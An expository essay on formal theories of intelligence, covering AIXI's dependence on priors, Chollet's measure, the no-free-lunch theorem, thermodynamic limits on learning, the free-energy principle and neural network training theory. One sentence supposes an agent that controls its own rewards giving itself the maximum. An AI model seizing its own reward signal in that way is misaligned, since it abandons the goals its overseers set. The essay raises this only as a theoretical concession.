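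Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such protection. A sequence predictor sees the right answer every time, whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it took. If Stay's first choice had earned a small reward instead of nothing, it might never have tried alternating and learned that alternating earned more.

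Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", exploits this. It starts with any computable habit, such as always pressing the left button, and a world that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the habit but gives no reward ever again after a single departure from it. The reference machine is chosen to give this world 100 times the weight of all the normal possibilities together. Departing from the habit could earn a reward of at most 1, and only if the world is normal, so its expected value is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. As long as AIXI expects more than 0.01 from the habit, it will keep to it. AIXI never learns otherwise, because the two kinds of world look identical until it departs from the habit. By one standard, the reference machine isn't very exotic, since a translator that lets it run ordinary programs takes only 7 bits.

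AIXI's universal intelligence score therefore depends heavily on its prior and on the reference machine that defines the score. Giving AIXI a dogmatic prior that holds it to the least rewarding computable policy can bring its score on the ordinary reference machine arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Leike and Hutter headed this result "Some AIXIs are Stupid". Changing the reference machine can also lower the score of an unmodified AIXI. If the machine puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on a world where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward, AIXI scores at most 0.001. Every computable agent, including one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine.

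Leike and Hutter also examined an older result, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Stubborn failed this test against Stay in the toy case, but only because there were just two environments. Another environment could give no reward for the first repetition and then reward only agents that keep repeating, and Stubborn would do better than Stay there. They proved that among all computable environments there is always one that favors an agent over its rival in this way, so every agent is Pareto optimal and the property does not distinguish AIXI from the rest.

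AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it is following. If it maximizes only the next reward, it also succeeds at predicting sequences, because expected future penalties don't affect its choices. But Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of reference machine. In 2007, Legg and Hutter had listed "objective" among the virtues of their measure, while admitting that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents.

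### Replies to the problem of the reference machine

The obvious reply is to require a natural machine, but it is hard to say what "natural" means. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among several simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and they found their rankings of simple agents fairly insensitive to natural choices. Markus Müller tried to define "natural" by how easily universal machines can simulate each other, hoping that some would stand out as the simplest, but the calculation has no solution. Requiring short translators to and from some standard machine would exclude many of the bad cases, though somebody would still have to choose the standard.

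*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that terrible decisions on some machines do not contradict Solomonoff's optimality results. Those results guarantee only that the number of errors is finite, and that number can be arbitrarily large. This is correct, but it makes the guarantee less useful to anyone who has to act within a limited time. The paper also treats Leike and Hutter's work as a partial guide to which machines are natural, since a good class of machines must not allow arbitrary weights.

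Another reply is to change the agent so that it explores more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. The conjecture is false because AIXI can fail to do so with a bad prior, but extra exploration helps. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Tor Lattimore designed an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible with any reference machine. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is the right standard. An agent can meet it by falling into a trap where no action brings much reward, because from then on it does as well as any agent could. Meeting the standard also requires the agent to take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

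A measure of intelligence defined using a reference machine depends on which machine is chosen, much as early temperature scales depended on the liquid in the thermometer. Kelvin removed that dependence by defining temperature in terms of reversible engines, but nobody has yet found an equivalent for measuring intelligence.

Rewards are another weak point. Legg and Hutter concede that a perfect agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces rewards with a function that assigns a value to each complete history, which lets AIXI pursue other goals. A best policy exists if this function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future barely affect the value.

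### An agent inside its own environment

AIXI acts on its environment from outside, so nothing that happens there can alter its decision procedure. A real AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world it acts on, and a change to that hardware can alter its decision procedure. AIXI's hypotheses also cover only computable environments. Because AIXI is itself uncomputable, none of them describes a world that contains it.

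*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct remedy, which is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same method as everything else. Researchers had generally assumed that this agent, called joint AIXI, fails, but nobody had analysed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter analysed it in about the simplest environment possible, where the reward always equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. A person would notice this rule after a few rounds, but they proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's prediction method never settles on it.

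The failure may matter less than it seems, because those sequences are uncomputable and, in effect, chosen by an adversary, and joint AIXI might never produce one. A standard adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to 1 also lets the method learn any deterministic environment. Whether it can learn environments that involve chance is an open problem.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer an earlier approach called reflective AIXI. It gives the agent and its environments access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what machines with access to it will do. The agent then belongs to the same class as the things it reasons about, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. A program can also approximate this agent, improving its answer for as long as it runs. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and treated the agent as just some of the bits in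 the program that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that this assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Reflective AIXI is therefore a promising formal treatment of embedding, but it still has unlimited computing power, which no agent inside a physical world can have.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes intelligence from the skill it produces. A chess program, for example, can have great skill because its builders put it there. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a stated range of tasks, taking account of what it knew at the start (its priors), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from those it practised on (generalisation difficulty).

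*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the definition as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required. Chollet measures all of these in terms of program length. If one leaves out the weights for different tasks and courses of training, the core of his formula for a system that reaches a given skill is

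$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

averaged over the range of tasks. Suppose the shortest program that performs a task well has 1,000 bits, and the shortest program that fits the practice examples supplies 400 of them. The generalisation difficulty is then 0.6. One system starts with 100 of the 1,000 bits and gets 500 from experience, so its ratio is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5), or 1. Another starts with 800 and gets 200, so its ratio is 0.6. Both end up equally skilled, but the first did more with less.

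Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, gives two systems the same score if they earn the same rewards from the beginning. An agent that had memorised AIXI's first thousand moves would therefore score very well, whereas Chollet would count the memorised moves as priors. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that favours no species, but Chollet argues that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks and that general AI should be compared with humans, starting from similar knowledge. Legg and Hutter's measure also depends on a choice similar to Chollet's choice of tasks, but theirs is implicit in the reference machine that sets the weighting, while his is at least explicit.

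The formula is exact, but it is as uncomputable as $\Upsilon$ because it relies on program length. Its denominator also requires measuring how much of a solution a system already contains, and nobody knows how to do that for a large language model. As a practical substitute, Chollet designed ARC, a set of abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force. An ARC score measures the skill a system reached, but not either term of the denominator.

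*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such puzzles may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea reduces to it. The first doubt is harder to answer than the second, because one would need the full formula to know whether the puzzles are a fair substitute for it. The second concerns Carnap's criterion of similarity, which a good enough set of laws could outweigh.

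### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both definitions require someone to decide which problems matter most. A group of results from the 1990s, mostly by David Wolpert, shows that this is unavoidable. The version for prediction concerns a learner that sees the right answers for some inputs and has to guess the answer for a new input $x$. Suppose there are finitely many inputs and $k$ possible answers, and let $F$ be the set of all rules that assign an answer to every input. Then for every learner $A$,

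$$\frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} P(A \text{ is wrong at } x \mid f) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

If all rules count equally, every learner is wrong exactly as often as random guessing. Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of this result in 1997, for methods that search for the highest value of a function without testing any point twice. Averaged over all functions, any two such methods are equally likely to find any given sequence of values.

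The proof for prediction works by counting rules. Suppose a rule assigns yes or no to each of the numbers 1 to 4, so that there are 16 possible rules. If a learner sees yes for 1, 2 and 3, two rules still fit, one with yes for 4 and one with no. Every other set of three answers also leaves two rules that differ only on 4. A learner who always continues the apparent pattern is therefore right for 8 of the 16 rules, and one who always does the opposite is right for the other 8.

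Some people have concluded from the no free lunch theorem that a general theory of intelligence is impossible. Bruce Edmonds used the theorem to argue against universal intelligence, and Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply to their definition, which does not weight all environments equally. Their reply is sound, because equal weighting describes a world in which the past carries no information about the future. With 20 possible inputs, there are over a million rules that assign yes or no to each input. Fewer than one in a thousand of these rules can have a description shorter than 10 bits, so equal weighting puts nearly all the weight on rules with no simple pattern. If the only possible rules were "always yes" and "always no", a learner could predict every other answer correctly from one example.

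The theorem therefore rules out any theory that ranks learners without assuming something about the problems they will face. A theory that makes such assumptions can rank learners, but its rankings are only as good as the assumptions. Legg and Hutter assume Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights they give those environments.

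Unequal weights are also not enough by themselves. In another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the reference machine scrambles each of the agent's actions with a random bit before the environment receives it. For any fixed lifetime, one can choose the machine so that all agents do equally well, much as in Wolpert's theorem, even though the weights still favour short programs. The assumption that simple things are more likely is therefore too vague unless it specifies the language in which they are simple. To say something useful about real learners, a theory probably has to describe the actual regularities in text, images and physical surroundings.

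### What the definitions have predicted

Goertzel calls Hutter's work the best example of deriving practical systems from a general theory of intelligence, and says it has led to some relatively practical prototypes. For most of today's capable systems, practical development came before theory. The fair test of the definitions is whether they led anyone to expect what those systems would do.

Mathematical definitions of intelligence had one suggestive success. In 2007 Legg and Hutter discussed Matt Mahoney's proposal to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, with a test of how well a program compresses text. Compressing text well requires predicting it well, and they noted that extremely good compression of dialogue would imply the ability to pass a Turing test. The best programs then needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, compared with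 about 1 for people. Language models, which learn by this kind of prediction, can now hold conversations. But the argument comes from probability theory and does not depend on $\Upsilon$, Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence. It also gave no estimate of the data or computing power required. Legg and Hutter reported the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI.

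Chollet's definition explains why a high score may be weak evidence of intelligence in a system that has practised on similar tasks. This is useful to test designers, but the definition doesn't give a law relating learning efficiency to another measured quantity. Newer frameworks haven't provided one either. Hochberg's *A Theory of Intelligences* (2024) gives equations that divide intelligence into solving and planning, but he concedes that his framework is not yet readily testable.

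*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond human level, offers a more direct comparison because Legg and Hutter are among its authors. It describes the theory of the ideal agent as well understood and places that agent at the far end of a scale of machine intelligence. However, it uses trends to estimate how fast AI will move along the scale. Computing power per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware by 2.5 times and the efficiency of algorithms by 3 times. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give growth of about 10 times a year in effective computing power. None of these figures comes from $\Upsilon$ or AIXI, and the report relies on scaling laws and benchmark scores to estimate ability from computing power.

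They also list recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, as one of four routes to much greater ability. A theory of intelligence should predict when such a process speeds up and when it stalls. AIXI can't improve itself, since it already has the highest possible score and unlimited computing power. Reflective AIXI also has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say how it would treat self-improvement is unclear.

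## What physics says about the cost of learning and prediction

Carnot found an efficiency limit that applies to heat engines of every design. Physicists have since found limits on handling information. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and under certain conditions so does remembering things that don't help with prediction. Some researchers have also proposed physical theories of intelligence.

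### The minimum cost of erasing a bit

A memory that holds one bit is in one of two states. Erasing it means putting it into a standard state, say 0, whichever state it was in before. Two possible states become one, so by Boltzmann's formula the memory's entropy falls by $k \ln 2$. The second law doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature $T$ this requires the memory to give off heat of at least

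$$E = kT \ln 2.$$

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published a lower bound on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature (300 K), this bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase up to 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

The bound applies to erasure, not to computation in general. Swapping two bits, for example, merges no states, because a second swap undoes it. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, later showed that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps, though this takes extra memory and time.

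A learner can avoid giving off heat in a similar way. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) points out that copying a bit into blank memory is reversible. A learner with unlimited blank memory could therefore store facts about its surroundings while giving off almost no heat, if it worked slowly enough. The memory would still have to be blanked beforehand. A learner that reuses its memory can gain at most one bit about its surroundings for each $kT \ln 2$ of heat it gives off, a limit the paper derives from an earlier result by the physicists Goldt and Seifert.

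### Brains, chips and data centres

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at Landauer's minimum energy per bit. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Takahashi and Hayashi assume that AI training chips perform 2.5 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per joule. At that rate, a 1,000-watt chip does 250 trillion operations a second, and each operation uses about 1.4 billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

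An arithmetic operation doesn't correspond to a fixed number of erasures, and nobody knows how many bits a brain erases in a second. So it doesn't follow that brains are much closer to the physical limit than chips are, or that AI could become a billion times more efficient.

Total energy is also a poor basis for comparing a language model with a brain. Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that training a billion-parameter language model on about 300 billion pieces of text took 7.3 billion joules. A brain uses that much in less than 12 years. The model is weak by current standards, and a 12-year-old can do many things it can't, so similar amounts of energy produced very different abilities. The estimate for the model also leaves out cooling, and the figure for the brain leaves out the energy used by the rest of the body and by the evolution that shaped the brain.

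Takahashi and Hayashi also calculate how much the model gained from its size. On a test of word prediction, it needs 2.98 bits to encode each piece of text, while a model with 410 million parameters needs 3.44. Over a billion pieces, the larger model saves 450 million bits. Training it took an extra 4.4 billion joules, so the gain was about 0.1 bits per joule. Over a trillion pieces, the gain would be 100 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi say that such numbers depend on conventions and are useful only for comparing systems under the same conventions.

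### Why useless memory wastes energy

Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, published in *Physical Review Letters*, found a connection between wasted energy and the quality of what a system remembers. They considered any system that responds to a changing signal, such as a molecule in fluctuating surroundings. Let $x_t$ be the signal at time $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the system. The system's energy depends on both, and each round has two stages:

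1. The signal changes from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$ while the system stays in state $s_t$. The resulting change in the system's energy is work done on it.
2. The system adjusts to the new signal by moving to state $s_{t+1}$, and exchanges heat with its surroundings.

Because the system responds to the signal, its state $s_t$ carries information about the signal. $I_{\text{mem}}$ is the number of bits that $s_t$ carries about the current signal, and $I_{\text{pred}}$ is the number it carries about the next one.

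Some of the work done in the first stage is recoverable in principle. The recoverable part equals the change in the system's free energy, which is its average energy minus $kT \ln 2$ for each bit of uncertainty about its state, given the signal. The average energy rises by exactly the work done. But the system's state now matches a signal that has moved on, so the new signal reveals less about the state than the old one did. The uncertainty rises by $I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}}$ bits, and the work lost is $kT \ln 2$ times that number. The system can lose more energy in the second stage, so over many rounds

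$$W_{\text{wasted}} \geq kT \ln 2 \, \left(I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}}\right),$$

where the two quantities are now totals for all the rounds.

Suppose the signal is 0 or 1, equally often, and the system records the current value almost perfectly, so that $I_{\text{mem}}$ is about 1 bit per round. If the signal stays the same nine times out of ten, $I_{\text{pred}}$ is about 0.53 bits. The system must then dissipate at least 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per round at room temperature for the other 0.47 bits. If each value is a fresh coin toss, the whole bit is useless for prediction, and the minimum rises to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the signal always alternates, the current value predicts the next one perfectly, and the minimum is zero.

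The proof assumes that the system starts in thermal equilibrium and stays in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature. It also assumes that the system's next state can depend only on its present state and the signal. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) derives the result again and points out a further assumption, that the system's free energy falls as it adjusts. Still and colleagues also assume that the system never affects the signal, so the proof doesn't cover a robot that moves its own camera or a chatbot whose replies influence what the user types next.

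The share of total waste that comes from useless memory varies. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found that in simple models useless memory accounts for all of the waste if the signal changes very slowly. For faster changes, they could only put a lower limit on its share.

The inequality doesn't imply that saving energy makes a system intelligent. A stone that keeps no record of the signal wastes nothing by this measure. Still and colleagues conclude only that a system with a memory must be predictive to run as efficiently as possible. They cite molecular motors that work at close to 100 per cent efficiency. This suggests that efficiency matters to living things, but it doesn't test how predictive the motors' memory is. The bound could matter at that scale, because a molecule of the fuel that drives such motors releases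 less than 30 times $kT \ln 2$. For a chip that uses over a billion times $kT \ln 2$ on every operation, the minimum energy lost to a useless bit is negligible.

### The free-energy principle

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has proposed a much broader connection between prediction and survival. His "free energy" is a statistical quantity that measures how poorly a set of beliefs accounts for an observation. For an observation $o$ and beliefs $Q$ about its hidden causes,

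$$F = -\log_2 P(o) + D(Q, P_o).$$

The first term is larger when the observation was less probable. The second measures how far $Q$ is from $P_o$, the correct beliefs after the observation according to probability theory.

For example, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that it has rained or not, and expects a wet street with probability 0.9 if it has and 0.1 if it hasn't. On seeing a wet street, they should raise the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.9. This lowers their free energy from 1.74 bits to 1 bit, the lowest value possible for that observation.

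In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues ask what a thing must do if it exists. They define a thing by its boundary, called a Markov blanket. A cell's membrane might be one example. Once one knows the state of the boundary, the inside gives no further information about the outside. According to the principle, the inside of anything that keeps a Markov blanket behaves as if it were lowering its free energy and thereby inferring what is outside.

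Friston and colleagues describe the free energy principle as almost a tautology and say that no observation could falsify it as a mathematical statement. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to calculate the path of a particular throw but not to learn how to throw a ball. To predict anything, a researcher has to add a model of how a particular system's observations arise, and that model can be wrong. The Price equation in biology has the same limitation.

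The free energy principle can't be falsified, but it still needs a valid proof, and critics have found gaps in the original argument. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, gave a counterexample to a central step. They also showed that the principle's supporters had used two definitions of a Markov blanket, one based on which parts influence each other and one based on statistical independence, and that neither implies the other. They left open whether the argument could be repaired.

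In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues worked through the simplest systems to which the principle might apply. The required conditions held only for a very narrow range of parameters, which imposed a symmetry between organism and environment that would be highly unusual in living things. They also argued that the principle describes an average over many possible histories, which may be little help in predicting what one system will do.

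Supporters have conceded part of this. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts the main derivations as largely correct, but conjectures that a version of the principle that describes a system's whole path over time would avoid the problem. Other critics had objected that things with shifting boundaries, such as candle flames, have no Markov blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that essentially all systems with enough variables have one, if the boundary is allowed to leak a little. That may preserve the principle's generality, but a principle that also applies to candle flames can't by itself explain what makes some systems intelligent.

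The best test so far is probably an experiment that Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, including Friston, reported in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (*Nature Communications*, 2023). They grew neurons from rat embryos on a dish of electrodes and stimulated them with 32 on-off inputs from two hidden sources. Half the inputs copied the first source 75 per cent of the time and the second source otherwise, and the other half did the reverse. Some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other. The researchers used only responses from the start of training to predict how the connections would change and how the neurons would respond afterwards. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted the learning in a way that fitted a change in prior beliefs.

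This was a real prediction about living cells, but it depended on a particular model of neurons. The researchers had shown that the model's ordinary cost function is mathematically equivalent to free energy. Minimising that function would have given the same predictions without any mention of beliefs. The experiment therefore supports the model more than it supports the general principle.

### Recent physical measures of intelligence

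Several preprints from 2026 define measures related to intelligence in physical units. Preprints appear without peer review, so their derivations need more caution than those of Still and colleagues. Takahashi and Hayashi propose measuring learning by the bits of structure a system acquires about its surroundings per joule. They base their measure of control on how many outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. For example, an agent that can choose among eight distinguishable outcomes has 3 bits of control, which they divide by the energy it spends. Their comparison of two language models illustrates how to report such figures but doesn't test a prediction.

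*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the goal-directed work an agent causes per unit of information it irreversibly processes. The paper extends Landauer's bound from heat to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum, and explores whether gravity could arise from limits on information. It also recovers a known equation for how measurement destroys quantum interference, which is a check on consistency rather than a new prediction. The paper relates the speed at which interference disappears to the power the detector uses. This relation might be testable, but it contains a constant that the theory does not determine.

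Fagan's measure also seems to reward the wrong things. It counts everything an agent's intervention sets off as the agent's work, so a thermostat that switches on a large boiler would get credit for a great deal of work while using very little information. Fagan can exclude effects that don't serve a goal, but someone has to specify the goal, because the theory doesn't.

Djordjevic (2026) objects in *Intelligence as Useful Structure* that measures like these don't separate useful knowledge from the rest. He counts only the information a system holds about things that matter to its survival or goals, and divides the increase in that information by the energy wasted in acquiring it. In his toy example, three agents each see two random bits, and only the first bit determines the right action. One agent stores only the first bit, another stores both, and the third stores only the second.

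| What the agent stores | Bits stored | Useful bits | Assumed energy cost, in units of $kT \ln 2$ | Useful bits per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant bit | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 |
| Both bits | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 |
| The irrelevant bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

Djordjevic calculated these results from assumed costs and did not measure them. He proposes tests, and says his theory would be weaker if a system's size predicted its success on new tasks better than its useful information did. He concedes that physics alone can't determine which goals matter. Someone has to choose them, as with the reference machine for universal intelligence.

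### Limits on energy and memory

*Informational Frustration in Neural Manifolds* (2026), another preprint, claims that physics also limits which tasks a system can learn. It argues that adding parameters will not help if the boundary between right and wrong answers is too complicated for the hardware to represent. One hardware limit it cites is the Bekenstein bound, which caps the information that a region of space can hold. For a one-kilogram object with a radius of ten centimetres, the cap is about 10⁴² bits. A current AI chip's memory holds roughly 10¹² bits, so engineers would run out of ordinary memory long before they reached the cap.

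A simpler argument does show that memory limits learning. A system with $n$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^n$ states, so it can follow at most $2^n$ rules. With 100 yes-or-no inputs there are about $10^{30}$ cases, and a system that could learn any rule for giving each case a yes-or-no answer would need about $10^{30}$ bits. Nearly all of these rules are patternless, though, like most of those in the no-free-lunch theorem. The memory needed to translate French or prove theorems depends on how much pattern those tasks contain, which this argument doesn't measure.

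Energy use is an even weaker guide to ability. Carnot's limit was informative partly because good steam engines came within about a factor of two of the efficiency it allowed at their steam temperatures. Current chips use so much more energy than Landauer's bound requires that the bound explains almost nothing about their performance. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute the diminishing returns from larger training runs to algorithms and engineering, not to thermodynamics. Even a chip operating at the bound would use the same energy to pick the best chess move as to pick the worst, if both calculations erased the same number of bits.

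## Theories of neural network training and the experiments that test them

Energy use explains little about why training makes one network more capable than another, but research on training itself can explain more. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues published the strongest current case that theory is following practice. They propose calling the theory "learning mechanics" because training moves a network's weights a little at each step, much as forces move objects through space.

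They offer five lines of evidence. Some simplified networks have exact solutions. Others become easier to describe in a limit, such as infinite width. Simple formulas relate a few large-scale quantities, such as a network's size and its loss. Engineers can calculate how some training settings should change as a network grows. And networks with different designs and training data often end up alike.

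### Deep linear networks

Physicists learned a great deal about atoms from hydrogen, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The nearest equivalent for neural networks is the deep linear network, which has several layers but none of the usual nonlinear functions between them. Its layers only multiply and add, so together they can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. But the network learns differently from a single layer, because gradient descent adjusts the 2 and the 3 separately, and the effect of changing one depends on the size of the other.

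Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such a network learns. They began by splitting the task into components. Suppose a network has to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One component separates the animals from the plants, and a weaker one separates the canary from the salmon. The first is stronger because it accounts for more of the data. (Mathematically, the components come from a singular value decomposition of the correlations between inputs and outputs, and each component's strength $s$ is a singular value.)

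Under certain conditions the network learns each component independently, as if it had just one weight in each of two layers. If the weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, the network's current estimate of the component is their product, $a = w_1 w_2$. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight and to the remaining error, $s - a$. If the two weights start out equal, this gives

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a),$$

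where $\tau$ is a unit of time that gets longer as the learning rate gets smaller. The same equation describes a population that grows exponentially until food runs short. Its solution is

$$a(t) = \frac{sE}{E - 1 + s/a_0}, \qquad E = e^{2st/\tau},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value. The estimate reaches half its final value when $E = s/a_0 - 1$. With $a_0 = 0.001$ and a strength of 4, $E$ has to reach 3,999, which takes $\ln(3{,}999)/8$, or about 1.04, units of time. The table compares this with a component of strength 1, and with a network that has only one layer of weights.

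| Strength of component | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned | Half learned with a single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76τ | 1.04τ | 1.31τ | 0.69τ |
| 1 | 2.35τ | 3.45τ | 4.55τ | 0.69τ |

A single layer learns both components at the same pace. A two-layer network has learned less than 1 per cent of the weaker component when it has half learned the stronger one. Its loss therefore falls in steps, with long plateaus between them. Engineers often see plateaus and sudden improvements in ordinary networks, and the formula shows that they can arise without nonlinear functions.

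The solution applies only when the loss is the squared error, the learning rate and starting weights are small, and the inputs are uncorrelated. It is exact only if the starting weights also line up with the components, though simulations from small random weights gave nearly the same curves. Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree like a family tree of species. The network learned the components in the predicted order and at roughly the predicted times, though somewhat late. They cautioned that the match probably depends on the problem.

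Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli later compared their solution with an older simulation of a nonlinear network that learned about living things, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). In both, the network separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. Children also tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones. The resemblance is striking but qualitative, since nobody used the formula to predict the age at which a child can tell a canary from a robin.

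The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes an exact solution for networks of any depth, trained on data of any structure, as the gold standard for understanding deep learning. Deep linear networks fall well short of that standard. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) treats them only as a model of how depth affects learning. They can't learn the rule "one or the other but not both", so they can't model what a language model computes. Theorists have solved some networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their data, but each solution covers a special case, and Simon and colleagues say no unified framework has emerged.

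### Infinitely wide networks

Theorists simplify the analysis of neural networks by treating a network's width, the number of units in each layer, as infinite. Similarly, a litre of air contains far too many molecules to track, but the gas laws are simple because they treat that number as infinite.

The first successful theory of training at infinite width relied on the fact that a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. For example, increasing a number from 10 to 10.1 raises its square from 100 to 102.01, and a straight-line estimate gives 102. Around 2018, theorists found that very wide networks with conventional starting weights can learn a whole task while their weights stay close enough to their starting values for this kind of estimate to remain accurate. Each weight barely changes, but there are so many weights that the output changes a lot. Training then follows the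 same equations as ordinary linear regression, with a fixed measure of how similar any two inputs are (the neural tangent kernel). For such networks, theorists can accurately predict the error on new data.

These networks became known as "lazy". Their drawback is that the internal numbers they use to represent an input stay almost as random as they were at the start. In practice, networks usually learn features, meaning that their internal representations adapt to the data. Anyone who assumes that networks are lazy will therefore overestimate how many examples they need.

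Lazy training also occurs in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network of 200 units learns to imitate one with three units. They ran it twice, changing only a fixed number that multiplied the output. With a multiplier of 30, tiny changes in the weights were enough to change the output, so the loss fell while the weights hardly moved. The loss also fell with a multiplier of 0.1, but the weights had to grow, and only in this run they gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used.

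Theorists then found a different infinite limit, in which networks do learn features. The conventional method divides the starting weights by the square root of the width, while the alternative divides those in the last layer by the width, which forces the other weights to move further. Many theorists now suspect that most practical networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones, so that extra width helps mainly by reducing the approximation error. Simon and colleagues call this the discretisation hypothesis and concede that nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. They say it would be refuted by a benefit of being finite that can't be obtained any other way.

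### From small models to large ones

Before training starts, engineers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. They can't try dozens of learning rates on a model that takes weeks to train. With conventional methods, they also can't rely on a good rate found on a small model, because the best rate changes with size. In one test on image recognition, it shifted roughly tenfold as the network's width grew from 256 to 8,192.

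Infinite-width theory helps explain the shift. A unit in a wide network multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the results. The initial weights are random, so many of the terms cancel and the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. A training step, however, moves the weights in a direction aligned with the current input, so the effects of these changes add up and their total grows as $n$. If every input has size 1 and every weight changes by 0.001, the sum changes by about 0.26 at width 256 and by about 4.1 at width 4,096. To change the sum by the same amount in the wider network, each weight change must be 16 times smaller.

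Most language models are trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Hidden layers have more inputs in a wider network, so their learning rate should be inversely proportional to the width. The rate for the weights that turn words into numbers shouldn't be lowered, because those weights don't have more inputs in a wider network and would hardly learn at a lower rate. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, gives separate rules for input, hidden and output weights, which lets engineers tune a single base rate on a narrow model and use it on a wide one.

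*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on several models. The table reports BLEU, a translation score where higher is better, and loss, where lower is better.

| Full-size model | Small model used for tuning | Result with μP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million parameters | 4 million | BLEU 35.33 | 35.00, tuning at full size on the same computing budget |
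| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | Loss 1.683 | 1.731, with an established set of hyperparameters |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | Loss 1.98 | 2.03, with the original hyperparameters |

The GPT-3 result is the most impressive, because tuning took only 7 per cent of the computing needed to train the full model, and the new model performed about as well as an original one twice its size. It is also the least controlled, because the retrained comparison model had a different attention mechanism by mistake, and the μP model needed higher numerical precision to keep its training from breaking down. The translation test is smaller but better controlled. The researchers gave the two methods equal budgets, repeated the whole search 25 times and reported median scores. When they copied the small model's settings without μP, training failed altogether.

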